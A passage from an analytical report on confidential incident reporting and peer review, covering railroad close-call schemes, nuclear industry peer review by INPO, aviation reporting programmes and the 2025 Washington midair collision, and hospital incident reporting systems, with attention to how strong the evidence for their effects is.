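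The difficulty at Site 2 is that the results were significant only when the evaluators compared periods of high and low use of the scheme. For derailments, high use meant any month with at least one report of a damaged switch. For injuries, it meant a period when the railroad was making changes that might prevent them. The evaluators reasonably wanted to know what the scheme could do when people used it, but a railroad deciding whether to join needs to know the average effect, including the months when people lose interest.

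The researchers also chose some outcomes and dates after asking staff what had improved and when, which makes chance improvements more likely to appear in the results. If a scheme has no effect and researchers run ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, they have a 22% chance of at least one apparent success. Selecting outcomes this way could not easily explain Site 1's result, which was far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it makes the less clear-cut results less convincing.

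The best reason to believe that the scheme helped Site 2 is that crews changed how they handled damaged switches. They used to repair the switches themselves to avoid punishment, sometimes badly, and the next train would derail. Once they had protection, they called a supervisor, who got the switch repaired properly. Snow, which can cause derailments, was unusually heavy during the trial, and the evaluators estimated that the reduction would have been close to 50% in normal weather.

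The FRA spent several years finding four volunteers for the scheme, rather than assigning railroads at random. It looked for keen railroads whose unions and managers trusted each other enough to negotiate an agreement. A railroad with worse relations might get results like Site 4's. Separate teams ran and evaluated the scheme, but both came from the same federal research centre. The evaluators' briefings also gave the sites useful information about their own fixes, and a railroad without such help may do less well.

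The trial therefore gives good reason to think that confidential reporting can prevent some derailments, particularly where fear of punishment leads people to hide damage. It does not support any single figure for the average effect. Speeding was the most common subject of reports, but the evaluators could not reliably tell whether it had decreased, because the usual measure is how many engineers lose their certification, and workers who file a report keep theirs.

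A later evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), did not settle the matter, because most participating railroads tracked reports and fixes too informally for it to measure results at each one. Of the 232 fixes it classified, about 44% were administrative, such as new procedures or training; 27% were signs, job aids and other messages; and only 15.5% were engineering changes, such as physical barriers, which work even when a tired worker forgets the rules.

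### Why the large freight railroads stayed out

The two passenger railroads kept the scheme after their trials, but both freight railroads left. Site 4's managers wanted to require every member of a crew to report, and the national unions objected. Site 1 left even though its managers and workers thought the scheme had worked. The FRA wanted to put anonymized reports into a shared industry database, and the railroad feared the public could still work out which company they came from.

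Other railroads had similar worries. GAO's *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, found that only 23 of nearly 800 American railroads were taking part in August 2022, and that about 77% of eligible employees worked for railroads outside the scheme. Some of those railroads said they already had similar internal systems, or doubted that the scheme would keep their information confidential. GAO also found that NASA and the FRA shared too little with the wider industry. Most of the scheme's safety newsletters were not on either agency's website, so a railroad that had not joined could easily miss a warning about a hazard it also faced. The agencies have since put the newsletters online and begun publishing success stories.

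In February 2023, a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month, all the largest freight railroads, known as Class I railroads, promised to join the scheme. A working group of railroads, unions, officials and others then spent nearly two years trying to agree on terms. The FRA disbanded the group in March 2025, saying it had reached an impasse.

Mathews (2025), in *Confidential Reporting*, blames railroad managers. Mathews, who heads a rail passengers' association and sat on the group, writes that the managers insisted the scheme would protect "repeat offenders" but never gave an example of one who had used such a scheme to escape legitimate punishment. This account comes from an advocate whose side lost the negotiation. The managers had some reason to worry, since some workers at Site 4 did file reports mainly for the immunity. But the four trials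 showed no sign that immunity made derailments more common, and the agreements can exclude serious violations.

About two and a half years after the Ohio accident, CBS News reported that no Class I railroad had fully joined the reporting scheme, though BNSF and Norfolk Southern had begun partial trials. The companies called the scheme cumbersome and no better than their own systems.

One such trial won little trust in its first nine months, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026). An unnamed railroad tried the scheme with engineers and conductors at three terminals. Review team members said that workers doubted the promises of confidentiality and protection, and that reports often lacked detail. Workers had reason to wonder how long the protection would last, because the railroad had originally planned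 only a 12-month trial and had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year. The researchers spoke to review teams, safety managers and inspectors but did not survey the workforce, so they could not say how common this distrust was.

The trial also showed that a lesson learned at one terminal may not reach the others. Each terminal had its own review team, and one team corrected outdated terminology that was causing a safety problem. Its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem but did not recommend a wider change.

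### How nuclear operators judge one another

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had not learned of that mistake when they made a similar one in March 1979, and part of the reactor core melted.

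The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of problems at each plant and warns the others. It also sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect every plant about every two years and rate how well the company runs it.

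The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO through interviews and documents for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that an accident at one plant could ruin every company. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each company's rating, which the public never saw. Chief executives with poor ratings had to face the people whose businesses their plants were putting at risk.

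A poor INPO rating can cost a nuclear operator money as well as embarrass it, even if no customer or journalist hears about the rating. Nuclear operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.

Private pressure can still fail for years, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's criticism of the management did not bring enough change. In March 1987, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC, because executives know that the regulator may act if they ignore their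 peers.

### Did peer review make nuclear plants safer?

Nuclear plants ran better after 1979. By the industry's count, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. According to the US Energy Information Administration, reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. A plant can produce more electricity without being safer, but the decline in emergency shutdowns is encouraging because frequent shutdowns are a sign of trouble.

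It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there was no comparison group. The NRC also imposed new requirements on training, equipment and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and many plants were young in 1980, with staff still learning to run them.

Changes in ownership explain some of the later gains. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold almost half of American reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associated deregulation and concentrated ownership with a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that changed hands with those that didn't and found that safety did not get worse after a sale and improved on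 some measures. INPO reviewed both groups, so its reviews alone cannot explain the difference. But the sales came too late to explain the drop in emergency shutdowns during the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some credit for that drop, along with the NRC and growing experience.

Peer review also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage.

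### Accountability to peers

INPO meets most of the definition of accountability because companies have to explain themselves to people who understand the work, and a poor rating has consequences. C3RS, the railway scheme, holds railroads much less accountable. A peer review team can recommend a repair, but managers can refuse to make it, and a railroad can leave the scheme. A nuclear company that left INPO would have to explain itself to its insurer and the NRC. This difference helps explain why every nuclear operator belongs to INPO while most railroads have stayed out of C3RS.

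Secrecy has drawbacks in both industries. Fear of a shared disaster gives nuclear executives a reason to put pressure on a badly run plant, but also to hide its problems from people outside the industry. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, spent years trying to obtain INPO's incident reports from the NRC. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. INPO had argued that companies would be less candid if outsiders could read the reports.

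People who live near a nuclear plant can read the NRC's public inspection findings, but they cannot check whether others in the industry consider the plant dangerous. Neighbours of a freight railway cannot tell from C3RS whether the railroad fixes the hazards its workers report. Either scheme may make the public safer, but neither gives people much evidence on which to base their trust.

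## How much of aviation's safety record is due to incident reporting?

Airlines have collected staff reports for half a century, and flying has become extremely safe. In 2005 the world's airlines had one accident for every 268,703 flights. By 2025 they had one for every 760,000, according to *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026), a blog post by the safety director of IATA, the airlines' trade association. The accident rate fell by about 65% over that period.

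Over the same decades, airlines also bought more reliable aircraft, installed better warning systems and trained their pilots in better simulators. Reporting probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody has managed to measure how much.

### How a report becomes a changed procedure

NASA's confidential system is one of several reporting channels in American aviation. Airline staff can also report to their employer through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement covering one group of staff, such as pilots or mechanics. A pilot who makes a mistake has 24 hours to report it. A committee of airline, union and FAA members then decides whether to accept the report and what should change.

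If a pilot's report is the only evidence of a mistake, the FAA takes no action and the airline cannot use the report to discipline the pilot. If there is other evidence, the FAA sends a warning notice or a letter of correction, and the airline may require extra training. Pilots who intentionally disregarded safety get no protection.

Airlines can also report their own violations. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that does so can avoid a fine if it stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. In flight-data monitoring, airlines download recordings from their aircraft and search them for signs of danger, such as an approach that was too fast, without relying on anyone to admit a mistake.

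Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system has pooled staff reports and flight recordings from many airlines. Each airline removes its own name and those of its crews before sending the data to MITRE, the research organisation that built the system. A board of officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions decides what analysts may study. The analysts' findings on airline flights go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry founded in 1998, which decides whether action is needed.

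DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US transport department's watchdog, describes one case that went all the way through this process. Airliners carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In Northern California, reports of wrong or overcautious warnings were increasing. Pilots who hear many false alarms may hesitate when they hear a real one. Analysts used the pooled data to find other places across the country where such warnings were frequent, whereas a single airline might have treated them as a local nuisance. The FAA then developed a remedy to reduce the number of warnings.

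### Better aircraft or better reporting?

Economists have many other explanations for aviation's improved safety. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, credit more reliable engines, flight simulators, navigation aids, weather forecasting and careful investigation of past accidents. They describe incident analysis as a more recent approach.

The evidence for ground-proximity warnings is particularly good. Oster and colleagues write that, among aircraft equipped with them, these devices have nearly eliminated accidents in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. There is no comparable result for reporting schemes, because they are meant to help prevent every type of accident and nearly every large airline has access to one.

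The timing of the improvement can't show how much of it is due to reporting either. The 1974 crash near Dulles Airport led to NASA's reporting system, but the FAA also began requiring ground-proximity warnings in airliners at about the same time. Either measure could explain a later drop in such crashes.

It may not make sense to divide the credit into shares. Suppose an airliner avoids a mountain because its warning device worked, and the crew believed the warning because earlier reports had led someone to fix the false alarms. The airliner would have crashed if either the device or the reports had been missing, so either could be given full credit. Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents 2026* (2026) attributes aviation's progress to both technology and a positive safety culture, which is plausible but leaves open how much each contributed.

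Of the 76 remedies the joint safety team identified between 2007 and 2013, only five resulted from the confidential reports and recordings pooled in ASIAS. The team usually studied the causes of past accidents. This count is a rough measure, because it leaves out any changes that airlines made after reading their own staff's reports, and one remedy may save far more lives than another. Still, the pooled data seem unlikely to have been the main reason for the improvement up to that point.

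### Do reports predict accidents, or accidents reports?

Gao and colleagues compared the numbers of accidents, safety reports and flights in the United States from 1998 to 2019. They found a stable long-run relationship between accidents and reports, according to a summary in *Research on Cross-Correlation, Co-Integration, and Causality Relationship between Civil Aviation Incident* (2022), a study of Chinese aviation.

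Statisticians call this relationship co-integration, which means that two series each drift over time but some combination of them stays steady. We can't infer from it which series influences the other. Reports might prevent accidents, or a crash might alarm pilots into reporting more.

A Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another, can help to show whether reporting prevents accidents or accidents prompt reporting. If accidents helped to predict later reports, but reports did not help to predict later accidents, the most likely explanation would be that accidents prompt people to report, which is not evidence that reporting prevents accidents. Even if more reports did predict fewer accidents, a third factor, such as a new generation of safety-minded managers, could have caused both.

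The number of recorded incidents can be a misleading measure of safety. In China it rose to more than 500 in 2016, yet the country's scheduled passenger flights had no fatal accidents in the 11 years to the end of 2021. Air traffic was growing quickly, which explains some of the rise. Chinese officials had also revised the definition of an incident six times by the end of 2020. In the United States, the recorded rate of controllers' errors near airports almost doubled between 2008 and 2011, Gerald Dillingham of the GAO noted, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But reporting policies changed several times in those years, so it was hard to know whether controllers were making more mistakes.

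Reading individual reports may be more informative than counting them. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots and found that opportunities to learn were often missing, especially when the cause was a pilot's poor decision, but that confidential reporting helped. This fits the view that reports are useful for finding hazards, though learning from an incident does not necessarily prevent a crash.

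### What auditors found in the staff programme

In January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine at the gate. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for protection under their airline's staff reporting programme, and the programme's committee accepted their report.

An FAA inspector complained that the pilots had been reckless. The FAA's representative on the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, obtained this confidential complaint and passed it to the airline and the union. The pilots eventually received warning letters, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 fine for the airline.

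The complaint led to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), which concluded that poor guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse of the program". The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from the program, as NASA's system does. The FAA objected that staff might be more candid in a report than in an interview with investigators.

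The auditors had the better argument. Regulators protect staff from punishment in exchange for information that staff would otherwise hide, and nobody can hide a death at an airport gate. But the auditors couldn't establish how often committees had accepted accidents, because the airlines kept the reports and confidentiality rules stopped the auditors from seeing them. Those rules encouraged staff to report, but they also made it difficult to check whether staff were abusing the programme.

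Many people misunderstood what the programme promised. In FAA surveys, 50% of respondents in 2005 said people saw it as an amnesty, as did 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007. These percentages are rough, since the 2006 survey had only 12 participants. But similar misunderstandings caused trouble at four airlines.

Pilots at Delta left the programme in December 2006. Delta wanted to interview pilots who had filed reports and sometimes give them extra flying tests, and their union objected. Pilots at American Airlines, US Airways and Comair also left after disputes about how their employers treated people who reported. At American, the two sides disagreed about whether the airline could discipline a pilot if it had learned about the event from another source.

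Delta's pilots returned in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. By May, US Airways had also restored its programme, and American was restoring its own. The pilots' objections were understandable, even though more training is a sensible response to a mistake, because a pilot who fails a flying test could lose work whether the test is called "corrective" or "punitive". These departures show a weakness of voluntary schemes. If staff or an airline withdraw, the regulator can do little except persuade them to return.

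The audit also found little evidence that reports were leading to changes. In one quarter, staff at one airline filed 310 reports, but the FAA's summary listed only three safety improvements and did not describe the other reports. At another airline, missed checklist items were the most serious problem in early 2006 and were still appearing two quarters later. A single improvement may address dozens of reports, and pilots will always make some mistakes. But inspectors weren't checking whether the fixes worked, so they couldn't tell whether a problem persisted because it was hard to fix or because it had been neglected.

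### A regulator too close to an airline

In the most damaging scandal, Southwest Airlines told the FAA in March 2007 that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 jets. The rules for self-disclosure required Southwest to ground the planes until it had inspected them, but the FAA supervisor responsible for the airline let them carry passengers for another week or so. Two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. Southwest later agreed to pay a fine of $7.5 million.

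The supervisor had treated a disclosure as though it excused the violation, which was still continuing. An airline that expects this has less reason to do inspections on time. In May 2008 the transport secretary appointed an independent team to review the FAA. The team warned that accepting repeated disclosures of the same problem "would undermine incentives for compliance". It recommended audits of disclosures and more analysis of the data to guard against abuse.

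Self-disclosure can still be worthwhile. If Southwest had said nothing, the FAA might have learned about the missed inspections much later. But the regulator has to check that the airline has fixed the problem, and its inspector should not worry about upsetting a partner.

### Data that inspectors could not use

By 2013, ASIAS had grown from 11 airlines to 44, which operated 95% of U.S. airline flights. It had access to more than 136,000 staff reports and recordings from over 9 million flights. Yet most of the FAA inspectors who oversaw those airlines were not allowed to see the confidential data, or even the trends analysts found in it.

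The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 37% of respondents had never heard of the system or knew nothing about what it could do. Among the 292 who knew something about it, 74% thought access to national trends would improve their oversight. For example, if several airlines were having trouble with a type of aircraft, an inspector could check whether another airline with the same aircraft had the same problem. The FAA had promised to share trends with inspectors by the end of 2010, but by the time of the audit it had postponed this to December 2015.

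The FAA kept inspectors from seeing these data because it cannot force airlines to share them, and other airlines might stop sharing if an inspector used one airline's recordings to build a case against it. The FAA also said it had never meant to use the data for surveillance. The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended giving inspectors only combined trends, without names, and the FAA agreed. This would preserve most of the protection, but passengers would still have no access to the data or the trends.

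The pooled data also has gaps. In 2013 the system had flight recordings for only about 41% of airline operations and almost no data from helicopters, business jets or private aircraft, which share airspace with airliners.

### The Washington collision

Sparse reporting and rejected proposals were only part of what went wrong in the Washington collision of January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people.

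That evening, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes near the airport, although enough staff were available to split the work. The controller asked the crew of a regional jet to switch to Runway 33, where the approach crossed above a helicopter route along the Potomac River. The crew of an army helicopter said they could see the jet and would keep clear of it by eye. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a microphone button and blocked the crucial words.

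The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter was supposed to stay at or below 200 feet, but even at that height over the river's eastern bank, it would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet approaching Runway 33.

In March 2025, the NTSB announced that it had found 15,214 earlier events near the airport in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other at similar heights. In 85 of these, they came within about 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said the figures came from a "voluntary safety reporting system", according to FlightGlobal. This was misleading, because according to the NTSB's later analysis, an FAA system called Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) detects encounters of this kind automatically from tracking data. ARIA recorded 390 encounters a month, which over 39 months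 comes to 15,210, almost exactly the total the NTSB announced.

So pilots and controllers had not filed 15,214 warnings that the FAA then ignored. Nor are the 85 closest encounters the same as the 85 reports that pilots filed through their airlines' staff programmes, which cover a different period. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board by the NTSB's head of safety data for the investigation, acknowledges that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted. The main sources were these:

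| Source | What it recorded near the airport | How people used it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines | 85 close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | The jet's operator reviewed its own pilots' reports |
| ARIA tracking | 15,214 encounters, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA staff reviewed selected events, mainly for broken rules |
| Collision-avoidance alarms received on the ground | About 15 a month, April 2023 to March 2025 | Analysts of the pooled data did not actively monitor them |
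| Radar-based performance data | 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet on two helicopter routes, 2018 to 2025 | The FAA did not use them to track close encounters |
| Army safety reports | No near misses | The army had nothing to analyse |

The FAA designed ARIA to find risky situations by objective criteria. The weakness was in the human review that followed, which focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. At Washington, controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep their distance by eye, so two aircraft could pass dangerously close without a violation. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", so reviewers used their own judgement. They did not normally look for pilots' reports of the same event.

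More reports might not have revealed every hazard. According to Price, 49% of helicopters on the route beside the airport exceeded its height limit at least once. Altimeter errors can be large enough to matter when the limit is 200 feet, so a crew might fly too high without knowing there was anything to report. Flight-data monitoring could have revealed the pattern, but the army had no such programme for its helicopters. The jet's operator monitored its own flights but had no access to the FAA's tracking data.

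Aviation Week's *Your Next Accident May Be Hiding In Your Data* points out that things are easier to find once you know what you are looking for. That is a fair defence of an analyst who had to choose among thousands of airports and hazards, but a weaker one of the FAA's managers, because tower controllers had identified this stretch of river and proposed moving the route years before the crash. The FAA removed that stretch from its helicopter charts six weeks after the crash.

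The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* officially attributes the collision to the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to avoid other aircraft by sight. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower's mismanagement of its workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors.

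### What an independent investigator adds

The NTSB gives the public a detailed account that names the organisations responsible, which confidential reporting cannot do. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board questioned FAA managers at a public hearing, published its evidence and issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Without the NTSB, the FAA would have been investigating its own air traffic control.

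The investigators' independence was important because the FAA did not always cooperate. Homendy told Congress that the agency repeatedly provided only some of the information investigators requested, or none of it. At the hearing, officials had to separate managers from their subordinates out of concern that the managers' presence was influencing the subordinates' answers. This kind of pressure would have been harder to overcome in an internal review, and passengers would probably never have learned of it.

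The investigators also found problems that none of the organisations had pieced together, by comparing the army's empty files with the FAA's tracking data, and pilots' reports with what controllers remembered. They recommended that the FAA define a close encounter and publish a database of where such encounters happen, which would make part of this work permanent. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous route before a crash, without learning which pilot or controller was involved.

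Staff reports can remain confidential while the public sees tracking data and the results of accident investigations, which partly resolves the conflict between confidentiality and openness. American law also bars people from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear the agency's conclusions.

But the NTSB cannot require anyone to follow its recommendations. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, it recommended equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft. In November 2024, about two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue further requirements of this kind. At the hearing in 2025, an FAA official supported requiring such equipment in new aircraft. The NTSB can hold an agency accountable by publicly embarrassing it for ignoring advice, but sometimes an agency changes its position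 only after people have died.

There is very little evidence on whether independent investigations sustain passengers' trust. Searle expects airlines to carry five billion travellers in 2026, but people fly partly because tickets are affordable and the alternatives are slow, and few are likely to have read an accident report. Research by Savage, which Oster and colleagues review, suggests that passengers barely perceive differences in safety between airlines and won't pay extra for a safer one. Passengers may therefore trust air travel mostly because crashes are rare.

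Surveys could test this by randomly choosing some people to read an investigator's findings after a crash, then comparing how willing they are to fly with how willing people are who read only the news. Reading the findings might well reduce trust. After the Washington findings, a passenger would have had good reason to trust the investigators more and the FAA less.

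## Has incident reporting made hospitals safer or more open?

Hospitals harm patients far more often than airliners crash, so researchers can count the harm directly. In October 2008, hospital care harmed 27% of Medicare patients in American hospitals, and nearly half of the harmful events were preventable, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. In October 2018, hospital care harmed about 25% of Medicare patients. Each estimate is based on fewer than 800 patients, so the two-point difference could easily be chance.

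American hospitals collected incident reports from staff during that decade. The reports may have prevented some harm, but they did not produce an obvious improvement.

### How medicine borrowed aviation's model

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*, which urged hospitals to set up incident reporting systems. The institute argued that hospitals could fix safety problems only if the people giving care identified and described them. Around the same time, 13 European countries began developing their own systems, according to *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*.

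England's National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) opened in 2003 and became the world's largest incident reporting system. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) describe how it worked in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* A nurse who gave a patient the wrong dose, for example, would choose the type of incident, the place and the degree of harm from menus, then describe the incident in writing. National officials looked for patterns in the reports and sent safety warnings to hospitals. General hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and about 1.1 million a year by 2013. Over the decade, about 70% of reports were of incidents that did no harm, and about 1% were of severe harm or death.

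NHS England shut down the NRLS in June 2024 because its technology was out of date. By then it held about 30 million records. Its successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), opened in July 2021 and receives about 3 million records a year, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. That is almost 30 times as many as NASA's aviation system receives. Staff can also use LFPSE to record risks that have not yet led to an incident and examples of good care.

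Hospital staff usually report incidents through their employer's own software, and the employer passes the report on. Hospitals did not copy the aviation system, in which NASA acts as a go-between and removes names. In Finland, a unit manager typically handles each report and may also be the reporter's boss.

### How much harm do staff report?

The HHS Office of Inspector General asked hospitals for any incident reports about harm that reviewers had already found among a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012). All 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system, but staff had reported only an estimated 14% of the events.

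Hospital administrators attributed most of the gap to staff not thinking the events were reportable, which was the case for 62% of all events. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Some of these omissions are understandable, because patients can be harmed without anyone making an error. A patient can react badly to a drug that a doctor was right to prescribe, and a nurse may see no reason to report it.

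English staff may have reported even less. A 2007 study by Sari and colleagues, which Howell and colleagues cite, compared patients' notes at one NHS hospital with its incident reports and found that the reports included about 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

In the inspector general's later study, of patients discharged in October 2018, hospitals had captured about 35% of the harm events. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14% because it includes events found by any surveillance system, not just those reported by staff. Hospitals had most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), according to Fierce Healthcare. They may therefore have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it. They were also no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm, so the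 events they missed were not all minor.

### Are hospitals that report more any safer?

If reporting makes hospitals safer, one might expect hospitals with more reports to have fewer deaths, more satisfied patients and fewer lawsuits. In an English study published in 2009, Hutchinson and colleagues found no link between high reporting rates and poor outcomes, which they attributed to how little staff were reporting at the time. Howell and colleagues examined the question again after reporting had increased greatly.

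They used 399,751 reports from 2011. The typical NHS trust had 5.9 reports per 100 admissions. They left out specialist hospitals, which are hard to compare with general ones, and tested whether a trust's reporting rate correlated with other measures of its quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures ranked trusts in exactly the same order, −1 that they ranked them in the opposite order, and 0 that they were unrelated.

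| Outcome | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, relative to the number expected for such patients | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Legal payments per bed | −0.12 | 0.25 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant in the paper's tables, although its abstract says that hospitals with more reports had significantly fewer legal claims. The link looks weaker still after adjusting for staffing and other differences between hospitals (p = 0.49). In the only significant result about claims, trusts with more claims per bed had more reports of harm, perhaps because staff file a report when they expect a patient to sue.

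With around 148 trusts, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.16 in either direction. The study therefore rules out a strong relationship between reporting and death rates, but not a weak one. Two opposite effects may also be cancelling each other out: dangerous hospitals have more incidents to report, while staff at well-run hospitals report a larger share of the incidents that occur. The death rate is also a crude measure of safety, because it is only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care could have avoided.

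The study compared different hospitals in a single year, so it can't show whether a particular hospital becomes safer when its staff start reporting more. But it does give regulators good reason not to treat a hospital's reporting rate as a sign of how safe it is. England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, was using reporting rates that way at the time.

### Does a good safety culture produce reports?

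Howell and colleagues also compared reporting rates with the NHS staff survey, which about 400 people answered at a typical trust. Reporting rates were higher at trusts where staff said their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23), told them what had changed as a result (0.20) and kept reports confidential (0.17). Rates were lower where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18).

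These links are real but weak. Even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how trusts rank on reporting. There was no significant link between reporting and the belief that the trust treats staff fairly after an incident, or the belief that it acts to prevent another, though both ought to matter.

Trusts where more staff had seen an incident in the past month did not have significantly higher reporting rates. This also supports the view that reporting rates measure willingness to report more than the number of incidents.

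A better culture may produce more reports, but more reports may also raise a trust's culture scores, because the trust has more incidents to tell its staff about and more changes to announce. Or a trust with capable managers and enough nurses may do well on both. One year of survey data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers would need to follow the same hospitals for several years to see whether the culture scores or the reports changed first.

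Studies of why staff don't report incidents give some support to the first explanation. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 studies with more than 29,000 participants. Fear of the consequences made up 22% of the barriers mentioned in these studies, compared with 15% for problems with the reporting process, such as long or complicated forms. But these percentages measure how often each barrier came up in research, not how many more reports a hospital would get by removing it.

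Safety culture could be valuable even if it did not affect reporting. Pinder and colleagues found that English hospitals with better staff survey results had slightly lower death rates, but this too is only a correlation.

### What happens to a report

*Experiences from ten years of incident reporting in health care* (Carlfjord, Öhrn and Gunnarsson, 2018) draws on interviews in 2014 with nine heads of hospital departments in Östergötland, a Swedish county that had introduced electronic reporting ten years earlier. It also draws on group discussions with nine of the nurses and midwives who handled reports.

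Most interviewees were glad to have the system. They said staff had once used reports to punish colleagues but now looked for faults in how the hospital worked. One coordinator described how excited people became when the latest incidents came up at staff meetings. One manager recalled that staff had reported a problem so often that the department had to buy new equipment, which solved it.

The managers' main complaint was that they saw too few results like this. One said that people would stop reporting if their reports did not lead to improvements. Departments passed reports back and forth instead of solving problems together, and doctors still reported less than other staff. Some people continued to file reports to attack members of another profession. The coordinators were a small group of volunteers who may have been unusually keen, but their account is useful because they had worked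 in the system for years.

A Finnish study seems to confirm the managers' complaint. *Problems with incident reporting* (Liukka, Hupli and Turunen, 2019) examined 16,019 reports made to one health and social care organisation between 2011 and 2015, and found written recommendations on how to avoid a repeat in only 426 of them, or 2.7%. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues, 2025) cites the figure as 3%.

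The 2.7% figure describes only one organisation. A manager may have fixed a problem without writing a recommendation, and one recommendation may cover dozens of similar reports. Many incidents need no new measure. But a recommendation is only advice, and the 2.7% includes any that nobody followed.

The American figures are somewhat higher, probably because they cover only events that harmed someone. Of 40 such events that staff reported in the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after five.

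Koskiniemi and colleagues analysed written comments from 117 Finnish staff, 52 of whom described problems with how managers handled reports. The most common complaint was that reporting rarely changed anything, followed by a failure to discuss reports with staff and a lack of feedback. One person said that nobody had discussed the reports with staff for at least two years. Another said they had filed many reports and the unit manager had asked what was wrong with them. People with grievances are more likely to write comments, so we can't infer how common these experiences are.

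Some managers also seem to have misunderstood the purpose of the reporting system. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* examines Finnish records in which some managers wrote that a report had been unnecessary because the patient was not harmed. Reports of near misses are valuable because a hospital can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

### Does feedback make staff report more?

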